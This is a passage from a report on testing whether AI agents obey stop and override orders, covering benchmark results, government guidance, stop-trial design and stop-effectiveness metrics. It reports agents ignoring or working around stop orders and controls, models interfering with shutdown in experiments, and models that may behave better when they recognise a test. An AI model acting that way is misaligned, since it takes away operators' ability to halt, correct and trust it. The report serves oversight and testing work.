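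Non-compliance also varied widely with the wording of the order. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of orders that simply told it to stop now, three times its average there. Kimi's highest rate, 7.4%, came when it was told that an emergency elsewhere had taken priority. In all three sets of recordings, non-compliance was lowest when agents were told that somebody had cancelled the task, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, although the study did not test that explanation.

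Non-compliance also depended on when the order came, but the pattern differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, average non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, and more agents claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, the average peaked around the middle. Qwen's rate on that benchmark fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end, largely because fewer of its responses called the order suspicious. A test that always interrupts at the same point could therefore make a model look much better or worse, depending on the point chosen.

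There are several reasons to be cautious about the low overall rates. The harness blocked every task command and recorded only the agent's response, so no live process was stopped, and an agent that chose "stop" might still have started again in a real run. Empty replies and some malformed ones counted as neither stopping nor continuing, so a non-compliance rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of responses were stops. All the tasks involved software, and results could differ for agents that handle payments or manage buildings.

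The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was about 95% or higher for the two benchmarks and 79% for SWE-chat. Transcripts of ordinary use scored 81%, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic to these models as real work. The 1.4% non-compliance rate on SWE-chat is therefore probably the most useful of the three, although it still depends on the agent having a way to verify orders.

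These tests all start after an order arrives, so they would miss an agent that prevents the order from being sent. Some models have interfered with a shutdown in experiments. However, Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the most comprehensive study used a single task, and that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up.

### Refusing a task and halting one

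Li and colleagues report much worse results from ControlBench, their benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks for agents. OpenClaw, a software agent, failed to yield to the stated controls in 63% of tasks when run with GPT-5.2. Adding ready-made safety functions reduced this to 58%, and a system that selected such functions automatically reduced it to 59%. The two safeguards differ by only about nine tasks, so there is little reason to prefer either.

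ControlBench gives the agent the whole task description before it begins, including a goal, a safety or control condition and a restricted behaviour. An agent can fail by continuing to plan after a stop signal, but also by giving unsafe help, attempting a forbidden tool call or working around a restriction. The figures above therefore do not show that agents ignore more than half of all stop orders.

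The maintenance agent illustrates the difference. Suppose it receives a ticket to switch off a boiler's safety limit, and the ticket also states that nobody may change safety limits. If the agent declines, it passes a test of refusal. Now suppose the operator tells it to stop when it is halfway through ordering an ordinary bearing. The work is harmless, so the agent's only reason to stop is the operator's instruction. An agent could reliably decline dangerous tickets and still fail this second test, as the OpenAI models did on the harmless server check.

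Li and colleagues say that the clearest failures occurred when a control had to persist across many steps, stop signals and tool calls. Their main results divide the failures by type of risk rather than by type of order, so there is no separate rate for stop signals. The tasks were also deliberately difficult, since they began as candidates written with techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A failure rate of 63% on such tasks is a reason to worry about GPT-5.2 agents in high-risk settings, but it does not show how often an operator's stop order would fail in ordinary use.

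### Changing the task partway through

An override requires more of an agent than a stop does, because the agent has to drop the old goal and then achieve the new one. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents can do this on 165 tasks using working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, starts each agent on an altered version of a task and later sends a message that restores the original. The message can be an addition, which supplies a missing detail; a revision, which corrects a wrong one; or a retraction, which removes a requirement the user no longer wants.

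By default, the message arrived when the agent's run reached 60% of the length of an earlier, uninterrupted run. Zou and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which the agent achieved the final goal within a given number of further actions, and compared this with runs that never received the message but had to meet the same final goal.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. After an addition to its instructions, it succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30, compared with roughly 13% when no message came. Mistral Large 3 did worst with the message, at 23%. Of the three kinds of message, revisions are the closest to an override because the agent has to replace part of what it was told. Opus passed 50% on these within about 15 actions, and almost no run succeeded without the correction. Agents could often complete a task without receiving a retraction, so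 success on those tasks is weaker evidence that they followed it.

Web tasks are difficult, and Opus might have failed many of them even with the right instructions from the start, so its 55% success rate does not mean that it ignored the other 45% of messages. The runs without the message show how well an agent does if it never learns of the change, but measuring how much the interruption itself hurts performance would also require runs that start with the complete request. Success generally rose with more interruptions, which is less surprising than it sounds because each one supplied information the agent needed.

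An agent can fail to change course even when it has no reason to resist the user. In one example, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, so its answer described the wrong journey. In the successful run, it edited the form, recalculated the routes and then answered.

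Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. They report that smaller models did worse with later messages. That may be true, but their table shows identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

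The score also omits anything the agent did towards the old goal after receiving the message, because it records only when the agent reached the new one. An agent that placed an unwanted order before correcting course might still count as successful, although that order would be a failure in a test of overrides for consequential work.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models earlier, while the models were still generating the reasoning that precedes an answer. The models worked on mathematics and programming problems without tools. At set points between 10% and 90% of the usual reasoning length, the researchers ended the reasoning, asked the model to hurry, or changed a fact in the problem. They then checked whether the final answer was correct and measured how much text the model generated after the interruption.

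When their reasoning was ended early on harder problems, models sometimes continued to reason inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. Requests to hurry usually shortened the output, but on difficult problems some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Updates that changed the facts of a problem reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. In one programming problem, the update changed the lowest possible score from zero to one. A model repeated the correction, compared it with the original problem and went back and forth over which was right. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after updates to this kind of doubt.

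They reduced the problem by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions but only partly helped on harder mathematics and programming. The result is broadly consistent with Biyani and colleagues' finding that agents complied better when they could check an order, although here the model was only given a statement that a check had taken place.

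Most operators could not use this remedy. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with models they could run themselves, because the commercial services they considered do not let users intervene during the model's reasoning. An operator using such a service has to wait for the current output to finish, or cut it off and start again, before giving the model a new instruction.

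## How is a stop test set up and run?

Published results vary so much between models and frameworks that a team has to run its own stop trials to learn whether it can stop its agent. A stop trial is one test run in which an authorised person orders the agent to stop while it still has work to do. It tests the model, harness, tools and queues together.

### What the guidance asks for

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in a blog post, ahead of formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* paraphrases the advice as saying that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's processes may not be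 enough, and that operators may also have to restrict network access and cut the links to the infrastructure that runs the model. In a separate statement on recent incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and clear response plans, because detecting a problem afterwards "will not be enough".

In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a longer document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.) The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The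 practices include shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before agents resume work.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. Their shutdown policies should cover unintended activity by the agent, failed controls and monitoring outages. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also recommend drills and independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

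The US practices concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. An operator may also need to stop an agent that is following its instructions exactly, for example when a ticket names the wrong pump. This is probably more common in an office building, and a test that includes only misbehaving agents would not cover it.

The stand-down drill that Homeland Security News Wire proposed in November is stricter than either government's advice in one respect, because organisations would give agents no system access until they were sure that the agents would obey a stop order. Organisations would run the drill with agents working as a team. Tsipursky's opinion piece for network operators, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives the most concrete procedure. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated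 changes, including a pending notice to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work and whether the logs recorded everything.

The drill is sensible, but a single stop halfway through one task does not test for most of the faults Khan found. To turn it into a measurement, testers need to add comparison runs, vary the timing of the stop, and watch the agent for longer.

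### What to settle before the first trial

The team should write down five things in advance, because each is easy to adjust afterwards in the agent's favour.

The test plan should first state who may order the agent to stop. For the maintenance agent, this might be the duty manager. The plan should also include a few trials in which someone without authority, such as a tenant, tells the agent to stop, because an agent that anyone can halt is also faulty.

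Next, the plan has to name the stop control and define its scope. If the control is the stop button in the console, the plan has to state whether the button stops work on one ticket or on all of them, and whether it also stops work that the ticket has triggered elsewhere.

The deadline for stopping depends on how much harm the agent can do in that time. Ten seconds may be acceptable for an agent that sends e-mails but too long for one that makes payments. Timing should start when the operator gives the order, because starting when the control server receives it would leave out any delay in between.

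A tester must be able to check the safe state. For a pump repair, the safe state could be that either pump 3 or the standby pump is running, no record is half-written, and a note lists the unfinished work. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages allows an agent to complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". The team should list the specific steps allowed for each kind of task. Otherwise, if the agent starts the standby pump after the stop order, the tester has to decide on the spot whether that was permitted clean-up or a failure to stop.

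Finally, the team needs a pass rule. A trial passes if no side effect commits after the deadline except the listed clean-up steps, the work ends in the safe state, and nothing restarts while the testers are watching. The rule also has to cover awkward cases, such as the agent finishing the ticket before the stop order is due. The team should replace those runs and report how many there were.

The team also needs a list of everything the agent can act through. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing an AI system's non-human identities before an incident. These include service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people; API keys, which programs use as passwords; and delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. If a key is missing from the list, the team cannot check that it has stopped working.

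### Harmless tools and independent logs

In most trials the agent should work with simulated tools. For example, a simulated version of the supplier's system accepts and records an order, but no bearings ship. Each simulated tool needs its own commit point, with a realistic delay before that point, because a tool that responds instantly leaves no time to test whether a stop works.

Testers must confirm that the simulation is cut off from the internet. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, describes tests at Anthropic in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A tester can guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment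 before every session. DIGIT reports that, for particularly high-risk work, the NCSC advises using a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded beforehand.

Each trial should begin from a fresh copy of the environment. If an e-mail left over from one trial goes out during the next, the testers will blame the wrong run.

Testers should judge the result from the logs of the receiving systems. The TechRadar piece recommends treating the agent's account of its own actions as a claim, and the same caution applies to the harness, because its dashboard may show only that it has sent a cancellation. The agent must not be able to change the logs, a point also made in the US guide, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* All the clocks must also agree. If the supplier's clock is two seconds slow, an order that commits one second after the stop will appear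 to have come before it.

It helps to record separately when the order entered the model's input. In one of Munirathinam's early tests, four Claude Code agents each ran a command on a server that had a notice telling automated agents to leave. The agents saw the notice only when the login software returned it with the command's output, and all four then withdrew. Counting commands alone would have classified them as disobedient.

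### Running one trial

A trial then goes as follows:

1. Reset the test environment and give the agent an ordinary ticket, with the instructions and tools it has in normal use.
2. Have the test software pick the stopping point at random, without telling the person who will judge the result.
3. At that point, confirm from the logs that work remains, and give the order.
4. Watch the receiving systems until the longest known delay has passed.
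5. Test the credentials, inspect the queues, look for running sub-agents and try to provoke a restart.
6. Compare the final state with the safe state and apply the pass rule.

Stopping the agent at random times can miss brief but important moments. Suppose a ticket takes 60 seconds and the purchase order spends 0.2 seconds between the request and the commit point. A stop at a uniformly random time would fall in that gap about once in 300 trials. Testers should therefore use random times in some trials, to estimate how the stop performs in general, and target particular events in others. For the targeted trials, the test software can send the stop command as soon as a chosen line appears in the log. Testers should report the two sets separately, because difficult moments are far more common in the targeted trials than in ordinary use.

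How long the testers have to watch depends on how far ahead the agent can queue actions. If it can schedule e-mails for the next morning, the testers have to watch until then or speed up the simulated clock. A faster clock saves time but can trigger timeouts that would never occur in practice, so a few trials should run at normal speed.

For the checks in step five, the tester sends a harmless request with the agent's own key, which the receiving system should refuse, and another through a session that was open before the stop. The tester also finds out whether each queued item is pending, is complete or can still be withdrawn. To try to trigger a restart, the tester reboots the server and sends a new tenant complaint about the same pump. The scope written in the plan determines whether that complaint may start a new ticket.

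### Four kinds of run

The team needs to run the same tickets without a stop order, because the absence of side effects after an order is evidence that the stop worked only if there would have been some without it. In these runs, the software still picks and records a random moment but sends nothing. The side effects after that moment show what a working stop has to prevent. These runs also show whether the agent or harness sometimes halts for no reason, which would otherwise look like good stop control.

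In message-only runs, the enforced controls are off and the operator sends the agent a message telling it to stop. These runs test whether the message reaches the model and whether the model complies. They are safe because the tools are simulated.

In enforced-only runs, the model receives no stop message, so it keeps requesting tool calls and the software has to block them. A cooperative model can make this test too easy by ending its requests after the first one is blocked. The team can add runs that replace the model with a simple script that keeps requesting the next action, much as Khan's probes did.

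Operators would normally use both kinds of stop at once, and the team cannot predict the combined result from the separate runs. For example, the message may lead the model to start the standby pump, which is the right clean-up step, just as the harness withdraws the model's access to the pumps. The building then has no cooling, even though both controls worked. A combined run can also miss a fault in the enforcement code, because a compliant model may stop before the code takes effect. The team therefore still needs the enforced-only runs, even if the combined runs all pass.

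Everything else has to stay the same across the four, including the agent's standing instructions. In one version of Munirathinam's test, GPT-4o obeyed the notice to leave the server in all five trials. When the agent was also told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check, it carried on in four of five. Carrying on may well have been correct, but a team that changed such a line between two sets of runs would wrongly attribute the difference to its stop control.

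### Conditions to vary

| When the order comes | How to create the condition | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Between steps | Give the order after a tool result returns | The harness starts another step before it reads the order |
| During a tool call | Make the supplier's system wait ten seconds, and give the order after three | The call finishes on a worker thread |
| While awaiting approval | Stop the run, then approve the pending action | The late approval revives the run |
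| Near completion | Leave only the final purchase to make | The model finishes because so little remains |
| With several agents at work | Give the order just as one agent starts another | The new sub-agent never receives the order |
| Under heavy load | Run 200 tickets at once and stop one | The order waits in a queue, or halts the wrong ticket |
| After a restart | Stop the run, then restart the harness | The harness reloads the run without the record of the stop |
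| With the control service unavailable | Disconnect the stop service, then give the order | The agent continues, and nobody receives a warning |

Eight conditions and four kinds of run make 32 combinations, or 640 trials at 20 each, and few teams need them all. Message-only runs are most useful where the model's response may vary, such as near completion. Enforced-only runs matter more for tool calls, restarts and outages. Teams should test the combined stop under all eight conditions, because it is the one operators will rely on.

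In the heavy-load test, the testers should check that the other 199 tickets continue. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns in its incident framework that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident extends may end up suspending the entire system. An operator whose only dependable control shuts down everything may also hesitate to use it.

The plan has to state what should happen when the stop service is down, since engineers make different choices for good reasons. Munirathinam's software for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, lets requests through if its own check fails, so that a fault cannot paralyse the servers. OpenAI's Control Room and Khan's gate do the opposite. An agent that can spend money or switch off equipment should probably halt during an outage, but then the team also has to test that halting suddenly leaves the systems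 it controls in a safe state.

### A drill for the maintenance agent

Tsipursky's two pending actions can be adapted to the maintenance agent with little change. In this invented drill, the agent is working on pump 3 and has three unfinished tasks. An e-mail asking the supplier to deliver a bearing is waiting in the outbox for 60 seconds. A £180 charge to a tenant's account is in a queue that another program processes at 18:00. A sub-agent is looking for a cheaper bearing and has permission to reserve one.

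The duty manager's stop button sends the model a message, ends the loop, cuts off the model's output and withdraws the agent's key. The stop covers the ticket and everything started under it, and its deadline is ten seconds. Pump 3 has not yet been switched off, and the testers watch until 18:30.

| Time | What happens | Dashboard | Independent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58:10 | The agent queues the tenant's charge | Running | One entry in the accounts queue |
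| 13:59:30 | The agent starts the sub-agent | Running | Two agents active on the ticket |
| 13:59:50 | The agent puts the supplier e-mail in the outbox | Running | One message waiting |
| 14:00:00 | The duty manager presses the button | Stopping | Stop order recorded |
| 14:00:02 | The harness saves the ticket's state and ends the loop | Stopped | No further requests from the main agent |
| 14:00:04 | The access system withdraws the key | Stopped | A tester's request with the key fails |
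| 14:00:06 | The sub-agent loses its model output and ends | Stopped | No reservation at any supplier |
| 14:00:50 | The mail program sees that the run has stopped and discards the e-mail | Stopped | The supplier's test mailbox is empty |
| 18:00:03 | The accounts program processes its queue | Stopped | A £180 charge on the tenant's account |

The trial fails because the tenant's account changed four hours after the stop order. The loop ended two seconds after the order and the dashboard reported this correctly, so a tester who stopped observing at 14:15 would have recorded a pass.

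Withdrawing the agent's key did not stop the charge, because the accounts program uses its own key. That program needs the same check that stopped the e-mail. The team should add the check and repeat the drill, preferably with a different item in the accounts queue, to make sure the check covers more than this one charge.

The matching run without a stop order shows what the stop prevented. In that run, the supplier receives the e-mail at 14:00:50 and the sub-agent reserves a bearing at 14:01:15. If the sub-agent had found nothing to reserve in that run, the lack of a reservation after the stop order would be much weaker evidence that the stop worked.

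### Override trials

In an override trial, the operator replaces the goal partway through. The maintenance agent starts with instructions to buy a bearing and book a contractor to fit it, and then the duty manager tells it to buy nothing and book an inspection. Testers have to judge separately whether the agent stopped pursuing the old goal by the deadline and whether it achieved the new one.

The agent must not be able to reach the new goal by accident. Zou and colleagues required every message in their web tasks to change the correct answer, so that an agent working only from the original request should fail. Their retractions often did not meet this requirement.

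Their method of timing the message is also worth copying. They replayed a recorded run up to the chosen point and then inserted the message, so they knew exactly when each interruption came and what had happened before it. However, a replayed run has no slow tool calls in progress, so a team also needs live trials to test the harness.

In Zou and colleagues' study, the new information never invalidated the agent's earlier work, but operators often override an agent because its earlier work was wrong. A harder trial would require the agent to withdraw a draft purchase order already in the approval queue, while leaving it able to buy the part from a second supplier.

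To explain a failure, the team also needs runs without the override and runs that begin with the new goal. If the agent fails to book an inspection even when that is its goal from the start, the problem is its ability to do the task.

### Agents that recognise a test, and tools that are too simple

A model may comply more readily when its input looks like a test, as may have happened in Biyani and colleagues' study. This matters mainly in message-only runs. It matters less for enforced stops, because the software has to block the calls whether or not the model recognises the test, though the model still determines which calls are under way when the order arrives.

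Testers can remove obvious clues that a run is a test. They can copy old tickets with the tenants' names changed, keep the agent's normal instructions and give the simulated systems ordinary names, avoiding ones like "recuse-demo", the name of Munirathinam's server account. Most runs should contain no stop order, as in ordinary work. The team can then check whether another model can tell the test transcripts from real ones and, if it can, look for what gave them away. Even if that model can't tell them apart, the agent may still be able to.

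Logging every real stop order in the same format as the trials provides a useful check on them. These records cannot replace the trials, because operators do not stop agents at random and there may be few cases. But if agents nearly always stop in trials and often continue after real stop orders, the trials are missing something.

Simulated tools contain only the delays and faults someone thought to include. A simulated access system may withdraw a key at once, while the real one takes several minutes to update every server. The team should repeat a smaller set of trials on the real systems with harmless targets, such as a mailbox it owns and a tenant account created for the test. If the real systems take longer to stop, the team should add those delays to the simulation and rerun the trials that had passed.

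### When to test again

A stop test result applies only to the combination of model, harness, tools and permissions that was tested. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, calls for "ongoing visibility and assurance". The parts of an agent change often enough to justify this ongoing assurance.

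After changing the model, the team should repeat the message-only runs and the trials that interrupt tool calls, because a new model may respond differently to orders and may request more actions at once. After updating the harness, the team should repeat the enforced-only runs, especially those with restarts and late approvals. A new permission may bring a queue or service account that no earlier trial covered, so the team has to update its inventory and add the new tool to the drill. Tsipursky would give an agent more permissions only after successful tests, and would require repairs first if a test failed.

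A hosting company can update a model without changing its name, and a supplier can change its ordering system without notice. A small set of trials every month would catch some of these updates, provided the team records the exact versions each time.

When a test is repeated, developers learn what it contains. They may fix the accounts queue because it appears in the test but not a similar queue for contractor bookings. Whoever runs the tests should keep some scenarios hidden from the developers and replace them once they have been used. An outside evaluator can do this more easily than a colleague, which is a practical reason to use independent auditors, as the US agencies recommend.

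## What should a stop-effectiveness metric measure?

After a round of stop trials, the team has to reduce a large set of logs to a few figures that somebody can use to decide whether the agent is ready. The main figure is stop effectiveness, the share of valid stop trials in which the stop worked. Almost any agent goes quiet eventually, so the figure needs a deadline. For a deadline d, counted from the moment the operator gives the order:

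stop effectiveness at d = successful stop trials ÷ valid stop trials

### What counts as a success

A trial succeeds if it meets every condition of the test plan's pass rule: no side effect commits after d except the permitted clean-up, the work ends in a safe state, and nothing restarts during the watch period.

A trial is valid if the logs show that work remained when the operator gave the order. The team may also exclude trials spoiled by the test equipment, such as when the simulated supplier crashes, as long as it lists the permitted reasons in the plan and reports how many trials it excluded. It should not exclude a trial because of anything the agent did after the order, since the trial is meant to measure that behavior.

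Sometimes the logs are not enough to determine whether a stop worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for withdrawing an agent's authority that ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence rules out any further protected side effect under the old authority, "not quiescent" means something is still active, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. The procedure never counts either of the last two as a success because of a timeout.

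A stop-effectiveness metric needs strict criteria because a system can acknowledge a cancellation, end its process and revoke its token while a message queued elsewhere can still trigger a payment. In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, two runs that relied on cancellation and one that only withdrew authority at its source let an already scheduled side effect through. Two runs that also had a barrier at the receiving system rejected it.

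Suppose 114 of 120 valid trials succeed, two fail and four have incomplete logs. Stop effectiveness is 95% if the team counts the four unclear trials as failures and 98.3% if it counts them as successes. Dropping them also gives 98.3%, so it raises the score almost as much as counting them as successes. The safer choice is to count them as failures and report how many there were.

### How late the side effects come, and how bad they are

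Stop latency is the time from the stop order to the last side effect that commits, excluding permitted clean-up. It is zero when nothing else commits after the order. In the earlier drill, where a £180 charge reached a tenant's account after the order, the latency was four hours and three seconds. If side effects are still committing when the watch period ends, testers should record the latency as longer than that period.

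Average stop latency is not very informative because most trials may have a latency of zero. The slow trials matter more, and a short pilot can easily miss them. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) describe a system that traces which agents have used a faulty output and cuts off the actions that output could affect. In pilot runs at three sites, the 99th percentile of the delay before a control command took effect was between 187 and 329 milliseconds, so they planned for 400. In the main runs, it reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. This delay is only one part of stop latency, but a team that based its stop deadline on a quiet pilot could likewise set it too short.

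Measuring the slowest 1% also takes many trials. A team needs 299 independent trials to be 95% sure that at least one is as slow as the true 99th percentile, because the chance that all 299 are faster is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

One failed trial may send a duplicate e-mail and another may send 40 payments, so the team should report the number and severity of late side effects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, sorts actions by whether they have no outside effect, reverse automatically, take effort or compensation to reverse, or are irreversible. Late side effects fit into the same classes. Reporting a count for each class is better than reporting a weighted total, which would require the team to decide how many unwanted e-mails equal one irreversible payment.

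A stop-effectiveness metric should count side effects from the moment of the stop order, because no stop can prevent what has already happened. Zhan and colleagues separate earlier effects from preventable ones in a smart-home test, in which a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule for a desk lamp. When an alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began work, seven wrong lamp commands had typically gone through and 13 more were still preventable. In their other workflows, the agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alarm, so a tester who counted only pending actions would have missed nearly all the side effects that the stop had to prevent.

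### Stops that are wrong or too broad

The team needs to measure the rate of wrongly triggered stops as well as stop effectiveness, because a harness that halts every run after ten seconds would have excellent stop effectiveness. This rate comes from the runs without a stop order. Munirathinam found no wrongly triggered stops in 60 such runs, which only supports a rate under about 5%, by the method described below. The team also needs a separate figure for the share of unauthorised orders that the agent obeys.

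In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) placed text in web pages to halt agents carrying out harmful tasks, then ran agents on 250 legitimate tasks with the same text present. They combined the results into one number, "cost per kill", which is the fall in success on legitimate tasks divided by the rate at which the text halted harmful ones. All four kinds of text they tried also disrupted agents doing legitimate tasks.

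A stop-effectiveness metric has to report both the share of harmful runs halted and the loss in legitimate success, because the ratio of loss to halts can mislead. A signal that halts 75% of harmful runs and lowers legitimate success by 30 percentage points has a ratio of 0.4. So does one that halts 10% and lowers legitimate success by four points, although hardly anyone would call that a working stop.

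A stop can also be correct but too broad. In the smart-home test, a separate automation agent that never read the bad schedule was controlling two other devices. Blocking every device command prevented all the wrong lamp commands after the late alarm, but also about ten legitimate commands from the automation agent in each run. The more selective Airlock controls prevented the wrong commands and let the legitimate ones through. The system's own developers reported these averages, based on five runs per setting. Still, counting the legitimate work that a stop prevents is a good idea for any operator who runs many tickets at once.

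### A separate rate for overrides

Overrides need two scores of their own, one for dropping the old goal and one for achieving the new one. If these were averaged with stop effectiveness, a high stop score could hide an agent's inability to change course.

Zou and colleagues paired each interrupted run with one that never received the new instruction, which helps to show how much of the success came from following it. For Claude Opus 4.5 with an added requirement, the 165 pairs divide as follows:

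| | Succeeded with the message | Failed with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the message | 21 | 1 |
| Failed without the message | 70 | 73 |

The agent met the final goal in 91 interrupted runs, or 55%. In 21 of those cases, it also met the goal in the paired run, where it was not told about the change, so these successes are weak evidence that it followed the message. Of the 143 tasks that failed without the message, 70 (49%) succeeded with it. Some of the difference within pairs will be chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical instructions.

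### Endings that look like stops

Stop effectiveness should be measured only on runs where the agent is still working when the stop order arrives, because a run that ended on its own is easy to mistake for one that was stopped. Suppose a team starts 200 runs, and in 60 of them the agent finishes its ticket before the order arrives. If the agent stops properly in 105 of the other 140, stop effectiveness is 75%. Scoring software that counts any agent inactive after the order as stopped would instead report 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. This error grows as the agent gets faster, because more runs finish before the order arrives.

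Lee and colleagues sort runs by whether the agent halted before the stop signal, immediately after it, later after doing part of the task, or never. Their headline rate excludes runs that ended before the signal. This removes mostly short tickets, so the remaining trials contain a larger share of long ones. A team can reduce this problem by sending the stop signal after a set share of each ticket's usual length.

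Scoring an agent by its own report causes another error. In Munirathinam's server test, when the halt came as a separate message, this would have raised the OpenAI models' measured stopping rate from 0% to 100%.

A model can also try to stop and fail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task. The command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Scoring only the outcome would have shown that the model kept going. The team should log attempts to stop separately from stops that take effect, because a model that doesn't try to stop calls for a change to its instructions, while a failed attempt calls for a repair to the harness.

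Step and time limits can make a stop button seem to work when it didn't. If an operator presses the button and the agent reaches its step limit three seconds later, the run is over but the button may not have worked. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can get published research software running, separates runs that the agent ended from those that ran out of time or steps. Limits ended 6 of GPT-5.4-Mini's 51 runs and 26 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The team can report a separate rate for stops by a limit. In trials of the button, it should set the limits high enough that agents do not reach them.

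### The worst condition beside the mean

Suppose the team obtains these results for the maintenance agent:

| When the order came | Valid trials | Successful | Stop effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| While awaiting approval | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| During a tool call | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All trials | 400 | 375 | 94% |

The overall figure is 94% mostly because the team ran 300 trials between steps. If each condition had equal weight, the mean would be 85%. An operator could not tell from either figure that stops fail four times in ten during tool calls, when the agent may well be placing orders. The team should therefore report the worst condition's result beside the mean and explain how it weighted the conditions.

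In the smart-home test, for example, one control blocked the faulty schedule. It prevented every wrong lamp command when the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, but none of the 13 wrong commands when the alarm came later. Averaging the two results would make the control look mediocre and hide how much its effectiveness depended on when the alarm came.

The lowest of several results also needs some caution, because bad luck can produce a low score. If eight conditions each have 20 trials and a true stop effectiveness of 95%, there is a 47% chance that at least one will score 85% or less. A team that finds a low-scoring condition should repeat it with fresh trials before redesigning the software, unless the logs already show a clear fault.

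### How many trials a rare failure needs

A clean set of trials does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each stop fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 120 trials, the limit is about 2.5%. A stop that fails that often, once in every 40 uses, would still pass 120 trials in a row about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

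Srivastava lists the number of clean trials needed for three limits:

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent trials with no failure |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A team that wants to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 stops therefore needs about 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs roughly 4,740. In the smaller test, one failure in 120 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 2.5% to 3.9%.

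The more often the operator will use the stop, the lower the upper limit on its failure rate has to be. With a 1% failure rate and 100 independent stops a year, the chance of at least one failed stop is 63%. Srivastava would have the team choose the highest tolerable failure rate before testing and accept the claim only if the upper limit is no higher than that. Seeing no failures in a test is not enough by itself. In one of his invented examples, a refund control has no failures in 25 attempts, but the upper limit is still above the chosen 10%, so the claim remains unresolved until a larger test.

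The 2.5% limit applies to the whole mix of trials that the team ran. If the 120 trials cover eight conditions with 15 trials each, a condition with no failures has an upper limit of 18%. The team therefore cannot quote 2.5% for stops during a restart if only 15 trials involved a restart.

All of this assumes independent trials, which agent tests often lack. Suppose the 120 trials consist of 12 tickets run ten times each. If the ten runs of a ticket always turn out the same way, the team has only 12 independent results, and the upper limit is 22%. Real repetitions usually fall between full independence and identical outcomes. Rerunning a ticket gives some information about the model's variability but little about other tickets.

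Software faults make this worse because they are often the same every time. Khan's probes had no random input, so a hundred repetitions on one computer could add almost nothing to the first, though testing on a different machine or framework release might reveal more. The formula gives a 2.5% limit for Munirathinam's 120 enforced stops, but that limit does not cover a stop that arrives during a slow tool call, because none of the trials tested that.

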